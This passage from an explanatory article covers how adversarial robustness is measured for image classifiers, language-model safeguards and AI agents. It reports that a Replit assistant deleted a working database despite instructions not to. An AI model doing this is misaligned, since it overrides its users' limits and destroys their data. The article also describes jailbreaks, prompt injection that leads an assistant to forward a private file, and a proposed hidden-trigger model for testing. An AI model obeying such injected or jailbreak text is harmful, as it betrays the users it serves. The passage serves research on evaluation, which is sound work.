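4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

Square Attack also helps detect unreliable results. An attacker who knows everything about a network should do at least as well as one who knows only its outputs. If Square Attack, which uses only the outputs, still lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points after the other attacks have finished, AutoAttack warns that its result may be too high. Croce and colleagues added this warning because Square Attack had lowered the score of k-winners-take-all by more than ten points.

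RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack scores. It excludes networks that generally have zero gradients, give answers that involve chance, or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences mostly obstruct the attacks without making the network much more robust. They concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard and that randomness can make a network more robust. Submitters must describe their method in a public paper and provide the trained network, which the organisers test themselves. If anyone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the leaderboard shows both scores and ranks the network by the lower one.

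### The leading scores in July 2026

These were the leading entries in July 2026:

| Images | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum change of 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% (AutoAttack only) |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum change of 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | Maximum change of 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) |

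The scores for a maximum change of 8/255 come from RobustBench's leaderboards, and the other two come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which used only AutoAttack results. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network that scored 73.71%. Even the network with the best score in the table is open to attack on more than one image in eight.

The leaderboard listed 186 robust networks, none newer than 2024, and omitted some strong results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, almost nine points above the leading entry, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

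### When the attacker knows the defence

AutoAttack runs the same way on every network, whereas an adaptive attack starts from a study of one defence and targets its weak point. The difference is clearest for MeanSparse, a step that developers add to a network after training. It suppresses small variations in the network's internal values, which is meant to remove the traces of an attack. RobustBench gives scores for three networks with and without it:

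| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to improve all three networks by one to two points. The adaptive attack used the same gradient method as AutoAttack but replaced the added step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Against this attack, all three networks did slightly worse with MeanSparse than without it. The leading Euclidean and ImageNet entries in the previous table also use MeanSparse, so their AutoAttack scores are probably a little too high.

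A larger correction affected a network that ends in a differential equation and was built on an earlier network. AutoAttack measured its accuracy under attack at 71.28%, which would have placed it fourth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Testers then attacked it with adversarial examples made for the earlier network, and its accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the earlier network's 66.56%.

RobustBench argues against requiring adaptive attacks for every entry as a remedy, because they take a lot of time and cannot be standardised, since each depends on the defence and on the attacker's ingenuity. An adaptive attack that fails may have been a poor one. Croce and colleagues note that other researchers broke many defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is, as with the one that Fort corrected, which had exceeded its budget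 twentyfold. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to attack published defences, and too few came forward.

Software may eventually do this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break image defences on their own. Their best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. AI agents have become much better at programming and security research since these results were published in March 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what an agent could do now. If agents can break most new defences cheaply, a leaderboard could run an adaptive attack on every entry, although the results would still depend on which agent it used.

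### Testing the attacks themselves

A benchmark also depends on the software that carries out its attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. (The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but its breakdown adds up to 650.) Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is either a forward pass through the network to get its output or a backward pass to get the gradient.

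For each attack, the researchers recorded the smallest successful change to every image and plotted robust accuracy against the budget. A strong attack makes this curve drop quickly, which leaves little area under it. They also built a composite attack from the smallest change that any of the attacks had found for each image. They then defined an attack's optimality as

(B − A) / (B − A*).

A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the area under the composite's. B is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds, measured up to the budget at which the composite breaks every image. If B is 9, A* is 3 and A is 4.5, the optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%.

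On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the maximum change to any pixel, two versions of AutoAttack's gradient method had an average optimality of about 97.5%. The fast gradient sign method reached 63%, and the worst attack reached 32%. No attack reached 100%, which supports the practice of combining several.

The same attack could be strong in one library and weak in another. In one CIFAR-10 test, AutoAttack's gradient method scored 90.9% with its inventors' code and 26% in a library called ART. By default, ART started the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller changes. The gap is partly due to the 2,000-query limit and might shrink if the tester allowed more queries. On ImageNet, with a maximum-change limit, the inventors' code did worse, scoring 39% compared with 97% for a library version that used a different error measure by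 default.

A tester who chooses a weak version of an attack will overestimate a network's robustness and may never find out. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that this could invalidate robustness certificates. AttackBench helps testers avoid the versions known to be weak. It can't detect a weakness in a network that all 102 implementations miss, because it compares each attack only with the best result from the group.

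### Robust accuracy at every budget

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change to each image that makes the network misclassify it. If that change is 5/255, the network is robust on that image at a budget of 4/255 but not at 8/255. A single run over all the test images therefore gives the robust accuracy at every budget.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combined such attacks into ensembles. The team began with seven attacks, plus versions that started from random points or aimed at a particular wrong class. A program allocated queries step by step, each time to the attack expected to give the largest gain in optimality per extra query, up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The team built the ensembles using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network.

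The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13 networks at the usual budgets. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger test.

| Limit on | Networks on which the ensemble was at least as strong | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| Sum of all changes | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| Maximum change | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

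For one ImageNet network, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 20.3% at a Euclidean distance of 3 and the ensemble gave 15.5%, so AutoAttack overstated the network's robustness by almost a third. The larger ensembles used more queries than AutoAttack, which needed about 7,000 at most on these networks. But for Euclidean distance, the 4,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 networks.

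AutoAttack holds up well under the maximum-change limit, which three of RobustBench's four leaderboards for attacked images use. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles are less suitable for catching masked gradients because they contain only gradient-based attacks and nothing like Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### Whether the rankings hold

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank all 30 networks, the groups of 17 and 13 combined, at a range of budgets. With a limit on Euclidean distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places as the budget changed. With a limit on maximum change, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because the ranking depends increasingly on ordinary accuracy alone as the budget approaches zero.

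To avoid choosing a budget, the team ranked each network by the area under its whole curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical network that matches the most robust real network on each image. On ImageNet, the network that led at the usual budget of 4/255 dropped to fourth. It had led by 54.1% to 54.0%, a difference of one image in 1,000.

Ranking by area still involves a choice of budgets, because it weights all budgets equally up to the one where even the imaginary network fails. Some of those budgets may be large enough to change what a picture shows. A carmaker interested in small disturbances would want a different weighting, and Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

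Changing the distance has a greater effect. The CIFAR-10 network with the largest area for maximum change ranked 16th of 20 for Euclidean distance. Its robust accuracy was 66.7% at a maximum change of 8/255 but only 7.8% when the attacker could make changes adding up to 12, enough to change 12 of an image's 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1. Its developers had trained it only against maximum-change attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten leading RobustBench entries under several distances, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. Rankings on ImageNet were steadier. The same three networks were among the top four for every distance, though developers had trained all ten ImageNet networks against the same kind of attack.

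The choice of images can also reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, a large convolutional network beats the vision transformer XCiT-L12 in robust accuracy, by 64.2% to 57.6%. On CIFAR-100, the transformer is slightly ahead of a network with the same convolutional design and a similar training method, by 35.1% to 34.6%. Croce and colleagues found more consistency across datasets with the same classes. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on its variants.

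*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different doubt about CIFAR-10. Simple detection programs and human observers recognised AutoAttack's 8/255 changes almost every time, and detection seemed to get easier in larger images. Other attacks succeeded about as often and were much harder to detect. Detectability matters to an attacker who has to get past a detection program or a human observer, but it isn't a reason to distrust a comparison between two networks that have neither.

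Small differences in leaderboard scores mean little, even when the test stays the same. If the 10,000 test images are a random sample of similar photographs, a score of 74% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points. Comparing two networks on the same images reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but many neighbouring entries are only a few tenths of a point apart. Shortcuts in testing can shift scores by a similar amount. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, left out the FAB attack and cut the number of attack steps from 100 to 40. Its scores were about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard, which is nearly the gap between first and second place on CIFAR-10.

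Large differences are more reliable. The weakest CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarial Frontiers*, for example, came last for every distance.

### Ordinary accuracy given up

Papers on robust networks usually give both ordinary and robust accuracy, but they rarely say how accurate a network would have been without the defence. Bunzel calculated this for the 186 networks on RobustBench. The comparisons use the best ordinary classifier on record and an ordinary network of the same design as the robust one. The table gives the average shortfall in ordinary accuracy, in percentage points:

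| Images and budget | Compared with the best ordinary classifier | Compared with the same or a similar design | Compared with exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum change of 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum change of 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, maximum change of 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

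The comparison with the best classifier exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that classifier may also have a better design or more training data. Comparing similar designs is fairer, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For CIFAR-100, excluding the approximate matches reduces the average shortfall from 17.5 to 14 points but leaves only ten networks. The comparison can also understate the loss, because many robust networks were trained on millions of artificially generated images, while the ordinary accuracies come from published results for networks that may not have been.

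For setting a reliability target, the loss of ordinary accuracy is easier to judge as a number of errors. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 632 of 10,000 unaltered test images, while the best ordinary classifier misclassifies 50. A buyer who expects few attacks but chooses the robust network would accept more than twelve times as many errors on unaltered images. The loss seems to be shrinking. For the maximum-change budget, robust CIFAR-10 networks published in 2018 averaged 87.1% ordinary accuracy, compared with 91.4% for those from 2024.

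Bunzel recommends that every robustness paper report this shortfall. Adding it to a benchmark would take little effort, and it would discourage developers from improving robust accuracy regardless of the trade-offs. However, Bunzel chooses leading networks by their AutoAttack scores alone, so the selection includes CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 entries that have since dropped to second place because of adaptive attacks.

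### The case for a fixed test

A common test makes it easier to tell whether defences have improved. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of zero. The best-known defence of 2018, adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, scores 44.0%. The best network of 2020 scores 65.9%, and the best of 2024 scores 73.7%. All of these scores come from AutoAttack, so stronger networks rather than easier attacks must account for most of the rise. The same test also revealed the weakness of four proposed defences, which scored below 2%.

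The rules about sharing networks also help researchers test new attacks. By 2021, the leaderboard's organisers had permission to publish more than 80 of the networks, so researchers can try an attack on many defences instead of the two they had commonly used. But Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee that a network is safe in use.

A standard could still use such a test if it treats passing and failing differently. If the standard requires a robust accuracy of 60% and the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 55%, the network has failed, and no further attack can raise the score. If its accuracy under AutoAttack is 65%, the true figure may still be below 60%. Comparisons between networks have the same limitation. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its robust accuracy after 4,000 queries is already below that of an established one after 12,000.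 The new defence would also score lower on the full test, but a stronger attack might still reverse the ranking.

A network that passes therefore needs further evidence, either from an adaptive attack by people who have studied the defence or, if the network is small enough, from a proof. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has both an AutoAttack score and a proof. AutoAttack shows that its robust accuracy is at most 32.64%, and the proof shows that it is at least 32.24%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

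## Language models and the lack of a formal definition of harm

People who test image classifiers disagree about budgets and attacks, but they can check each answer against a label. A language model's answers have no label to match. The model takes in a text x and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is

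p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The pick is usually random, so the same request can get a refusal one minute and a full answer the next.

Suppose a company wants a robustness requirement for a chatbot, like the carmaker's for its sign reader, and begins with "the chatbot must not give harmful answers". The chatbot drafts letters, explains medicines and writes programs, so the requirement can't be defined as accuracy on a single task. People also disagree about what counts as a failure. An explanation of how a poison acts may help a pharmacology student or a murderer. Perturbation sets for images include only inputs close to an original, because a larger change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, should change the answer. Bomb-making instructions are unacceptable whatever the user typed, so an attacker has no reason to keep a prompt close to an original.

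### Seven difficulties

Four researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the university ETH Zurich think this has left research on attacks and defences worse off than before. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field never solved its image problems and has now moved to problems that are harder to define, to solve and to evaluate. They divide the trouble into seven parts:

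| Harder to | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Defining success | Whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion |
| Define | Bounding attacks | Any text is a permitted input, and some attackers may also retrain the model |
| Define | Delimiting data | Training data cover much of the internet and contain many near-copies, so single examples have no clear edges |
| Solve | Searching for attacks | Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradients are a poor guide |
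| Solve | Building principled defences | Proofs need a defined set of attacks, so developers mostly train against known attacks or add filters |
| Evaluate | Measuring harm and usefulness | Another language model usually judges the answers, and a model that refuses everything is safe but useless |
| Evaluate | Reproducing results | Many leading models are closed and change without notice |

Rando and colleagues' main case study is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks raise every difficulty except the one about data. In early studies, researchers judged whether an attack had worked by searching the answer for stock refusal phrases. Most researchers now ask a second language model whether the answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues consider this circular, because nobody has defined harm for the second model either. They also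 report that people still find stronger jailbreaks than programs do, the opposite of what happens with images. Their evidence dates from 2024, and AI agents have improved a great deal since.

Another case study concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email in the user's inbox. Success can be easy to check, for example by seeing whether the assistant forwarded a private file. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this, although their summary table lists "defining success" as a problem for prompt injection. The other difficulties remain, since a realistic test needs a simulated office full of tools and the attacker may write anything. But the example suggests that the missing definition has more to do with harm than with language models, because a program can often recognise a failure when that failure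 is an action.

The data problem is clearest in machine unlearning, which means removing examples or knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning once had an exact definition, which required a model that had unlearned an example to be indistinguishable from one that had never trained on it. Developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the model's other knowledge of virology. They can't specify that goal as a list of training examples, because the knowledge is spread over many documents that are harmless on their own.

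The paper's argument supports the claim that researchers can't reliably tell whether they are making progress, which is weaker than the claim in its full title that the field "is not making any progress". Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack.

### From a request to an attack success rate

The usual score for a language model's safeguards is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how testers produce it:

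1. They collect a set of requests that a safe model should supposedly refuse.
2. They apply an attack to each request, which usually means rewording it or adding text.
3. They send the result to the model under test and record one or more answers.
4. A judge model reads the original request and the answer, and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless.
5. They combine the verdicts for each request and report the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

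The last step can produce large differences in measured success rates. In one comparison that the team at Microsoft re-examined, a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. But the testers scored only one answer per request for the established attack, and counted the new one as successful if any of 392 tries worked. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and allowed 50 tries at each, the success rate was 83%. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

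An attack success rate for one attempt can't be compared with a rate for 392 attempts, just as a failure rate per demand can't be compared with a failure rate per year. A requirement for a chatbot therefore has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

The judge adds errors of its own. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For single attempts, the expected score is

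reported rate = tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems, where half of each system's answers are harmful (α = 0.5). The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. On the first system, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful answers is 0.46. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 0.60. The second system looks considerably worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

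The formula matters even more for rare failures. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a system that gives harmful answers 1% of the time gets a reported rate of 5.9%, and a system that never does so gets 5%. Solving for α gives

α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f),

so a tester who knows t and f can correct the score. They have to know both for the particular model and attack, however, and if the judge is close to guessing, t and f are nearly equal and the correction is worthless.

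### What judges get wrong

Rando and colleagues object that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker. This is unfair when a test includes requests that don't deserve a refusal. One set of 160 requests, meant to break AI companies' usage rules, includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in its political activities category against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the whole set without any attack, perhaps only because those requests were reasonable to answer.

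Judges also flag harmless answers. Some attacks confuse a model so badly that it produces nonsense or invented instructions, which a judge may flag because of the alarming vocabulary. One research team found that its judge had flagged answers consisting only of the markers for an unknown word or the end of a text. People can misjudge answers too. Rando and colleagues point out that someone without expert knowledge can't tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

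Testing is more awkward when the defence resembles the judge. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks harmful answers, and the filter is much like the judge that will score the test. The filter removes nearly everything the judge would have flagged, so the reported attack success rate drops almost to zero. The more closely the filter resembles the judge, the better the defence scores, but harmful answers that both miss still reach the user, and the test can't detect them.

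### Measured error rates

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest of the recent checks against human judgement. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. A first judge picked out answers it considered harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. By that standard, only 1,437 of the answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts.)

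The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of another's. A second judge, tested on answers to several attacks, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, at best a little better than guessing. Agreement among the judges did not reliably mean they were right, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. In one comparison, the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful. The attack with the highest reported rate then had the lowest.

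People rated only answers that the first judge had already flagged, so the sample behind these figures leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right and contains many answers that a similar program had misjudged. The figures show that judges do badly on hard cases, but they do not establish the paper's broader claim that judges are on average barely better than a coin flip.

*GuidedBench* (2025) provides contrary evidence. Two experts labelled 700 answers drawn at random from 32,491. Three language models agreed with the experts on 89% to 97% of these answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 93%.

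A judge can agree with people on most answers and still be wrong about most of the answers it flags as harmful. If ten of 1,000 answers are harmful, a judge that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest agrees with people 97% of the time. But only nine of the roughly 39 answers it flags, or 23%, are harmful. When an attack makes thousands of attempts at each request, the judge has thousands of chances to wrongly flag an answer. High agreement on a random sample is therefore no reason to trust a high attack success rate.

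Automatic graders also don't always err in the same direction. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 answers without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts. The person counted 494 successful attacks and the grader only 402. The person agreed with 85% of the successes the grader reported, but the grader missed 31% of those the person found. The grader had given conflicting verdicts or abstained on most of these answers, and one person's labels are a weak standard of truth. Still, the grader's errors here made the attacks look weaker, whereas the errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made them look stronger, so testers can't correct for both with one standard adjustment.

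### Closed models that change

Anyone can easily repeat an image experiment on a public network by downloading the same file, but researchers can reach many language models only through a company's servers. The company may replace the model, add a filter or change hidden instructions without telling anyone. If an attack that worked in March fails in June, an outsider can't tell whether the model became more robust or the company blocked that one attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) cites a 2023 attack that researchers developed on open models and that also worked on the largest closed ones. Some of the closed models soon resisted it, for reasons that remain unclear.

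The judge may be a closed model too, in which case it changes along with the model being tested. Some researchers can't run the test at all. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed models partly because sending harmful text for judgement often got accounts suspended.

Companies have a good reason for these changes, because fixing a known weakness matters more than letting academics repeat an experiment. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company can often adjust its filters within one to ten days of learning about a weakness. But every fix makes earlier test results less relevant, and Anthropic warns that its largest tests used earlier filters than the ones it deployed. The same model can also have different safeguards on different platforms. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore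 recommends a separate report for each major version of the service.

Open models solve only part of this. Schwinn and colleagues list details that can change a result even when the model, data and attack stay the same, including how the software splits text into tokens and how precisely it stores the model's numbers.

### Smaller problems with checkable answers

Schwinn and colleagues propose that researchers stop trying to measure everything at once. They argue that current tests mix up alignment (whether a developer has trained a model to behave as intended) with robustness (whether that behaviour survives an attack). HarmBench, for instance, includes requests for copyrighted text. A model whose developer never tried to stop it from reproducing such text will do badly on these requests, even though no attack has overcome a safeguard.

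They propose that each data set should cover one narrow, simple failure, such as the use of slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than "harm". They also argue that researchers should compare attacks on objectives they can measure directly, without a judge, and that academic work should favour open models and shared leaderboards over breaking the newest commercial system. Companies, they suggest, could give researchers access to unchanging versions of their models for a guaranteed period.

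The most interesting proposal is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a particular hidden trigger. An attack succeeds if it extracts the key, so nobody has to judge whether an output is harmful. The trigger also gives testers a way to check their attacks. Image researchers already have such a check, because an attacker with no limit on changes to the input can always fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture. If a defence seems to survive an unlimited attack, the test is broken. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on their input, which leaves testers unsure whether the model is strong or the attack is weak. Because the hidden trigger guarantees that a successful input exists, testers know that a failed attack has missed one.

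Rando and colleagues similarly call for work on narrow, formal sub-problems. They distinguish research that exposes real weaknesses, where a vague notion of harm may be good enough, from research that aims at scientific understanding, and they want researchers to state which of the two each paper is. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, there is little hope of progress on broad ones.

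The history of image classifiers partly supports both sides. A fixed distance let researchers expose weak defences and measure progress, but it also led many of them to spend a decade on attackers who, according to Gilmer and colleagues, didn't exist. Schwinn and colleagues accept that narrow problems may widen the gap between research and real threats. They cite simple rewordings, found by hand but missed by automated attacks, that got past the safeguards of most leading models. Narrow problems may also leave out serious harms, since a model that never prints a slur may still help someone build a weapon.

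Narrowing a test to whatever is easy to judge can also leave out important requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a subset of 41 requests on which judges do best, but this raises their average accuracy only to 70%, from either 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). The researchers chose the requests using the same accuracy results they then reported, so the improvement may shrink on new answers.

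### Real attackers and stronger safeguards

Rando and colleagues fairly present the counterargument that the unlimited attacker is the real problem and researchers were right to turn to it. Researchers could have invented toy problems for text, such as attacks that may add only a fixed number of words, but they largely chose not to. In effect, they did what Gilmer and colleagues had asked of image research, but lost a clean measurement. This approach was reasonable for finding weaknesses, since one convincing jailbreak proves that a model can fail. It works badly for comparing two models or showing that a model meets a requirement.

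Others expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a defense only has to keep certain outputs from appearing, whereas an image classifier must still label a cat as a cat. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can appear in many forms, and that a user can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones. Even if a model follows a rule that no answer may contain certain instructions, a user may therefore be able to piece them together from twenty answers.

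The strongest evidence that safeguards are improving comes from experts' attempts to break them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. Experts needed 40 times longer to find one for biological misuse in one model than in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

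The improvement is also uneven. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes a model that took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the gains to effort and investment rather than to more capable models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports the cost of breaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken.

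Hours and dollars are useful units because they allow for the possibility that a determined attacker will eventually succeed. But they measure the time and money that particular testers needed with particular methods, and both can fall sharply when someone publishes a better attack. Rando and colleagues add that making the average attack harder is different from securing a model against the worst one.

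### A requirement for one class of harm

The uneven results suggest a more practical reply, that a requirement becomes much clearer when it covers a single kind of harm. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends starting this way. In the first of its five steps, a developer turns a usage rule into a requirement, so that "users are not allowed" to carry out malicious cyber attacks becomes "safeguards must prevent" them from doing so. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions. The later steps cover the safeguards themselves, evidence that they work, regular reassessment and a decision on whether all this is enough. The new wording still doesn't define a malicious cyber attack, so the requirement's clarity depends mostly on the details the developer adds.

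When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) narrows this requirement to attacks by individuals or groups with a basic technical education, roughly an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic expected these attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the safeguards are mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks that reliably yield detailed and accurate help. The requirement does not cover other kinds of harm, jailbreaks that work only on isolated questions, or single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

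Of the five parts of a reliability target, this handles the failure definition and the operating conditions well but lacks a tolerated probability. Anthropic says a quantitative target is hard to identify because no solid statistics exist on how often AI would help someone build such a weapon. It instead required "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, which leaves the company to decide what counts as significant.

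The narrow scope did make testing more objective. In a public challenge, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an earlier version of the filters. Graders counted how many specific details from a prepared list each answer contained, so vague or invented answers scored low. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed an average of 50 hours each, and at least 33.

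It also compares the successful answers with those of a model without safeguards, and describes the unprotected model's scores as consistently much higher. That is true for seven of the eight questions, but on the other, the participants averaged 4.8 points and the unprotected model 4.4. The comparison means little because participants usually moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

The challenge's results may not carry over to the deployed system. Anthropic warns that the deployed filters were smaller and set to block fewer legitimate requests, either of which could make them easier to evade. They also covered only biological weapons at first, while the challenge concerned chemical ones. The requirement has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) page, the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since.

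Other developers may define or test such a requirement differently. GovAI, a research organisation, finds no agreed method of judging safeguards even for biological misuse, and asks companies to report results on shared benchmarks along with the proportion of harmless requests their safeguards block. For cyber attacks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which is open for comment until 21 December 2026. The scale gives each jailbreak 0 to 3 points each for how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The score for added capability compares the jailbroken model with tools that attackers can already get. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak will earn fewer points, so each rating will need a date.

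## Reliability metrics for AI agents

A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and lets it decide how to use them. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, can look up a booking, move a passenger to another flight and issue a refund. Success is easier to check than with a chatbot, because the airline's database shows whether the right refund went out. But mistakes take effect immediately. In 2025 an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions not to.

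Researchers usually compare agents by accuracy, the share of tasks they complete in a single attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that accuracy hides most of what a reliability engineer needs to know. Two agents may each handle 80% of refunds correctly, but one always fails on the same fifth of requests and the other fails at random. One may misfile a document where the other deletes it. The team, at Princeton University, looked for concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and arrived at four dimensions with twelve measures:

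| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Tool faults, reformatted data, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
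| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

### How the scores work

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times, records the share of successful runs p, and averages this quantity over all tasks:

(2p − 1)².

Success on four of five runs gives a score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and success on all five gives 1. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because the formula measures consistency regardless of whether the results are right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of programming agents, uses the term "reliable-but-invalid" for the dangerous case in which an agent returns the same faulty repair on every run.

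Five runs also inflate the score slightly. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and such an agent would average 0.2. The formula in the team's first draft was worse because it gave 0 to every task with mixed results, which meant 4 successes out of 5 counted the same as an even split. Four readers noticed the error, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public scoreboard, now uses the corrected formula.

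Robustness is a ratio:

min(accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, 1).

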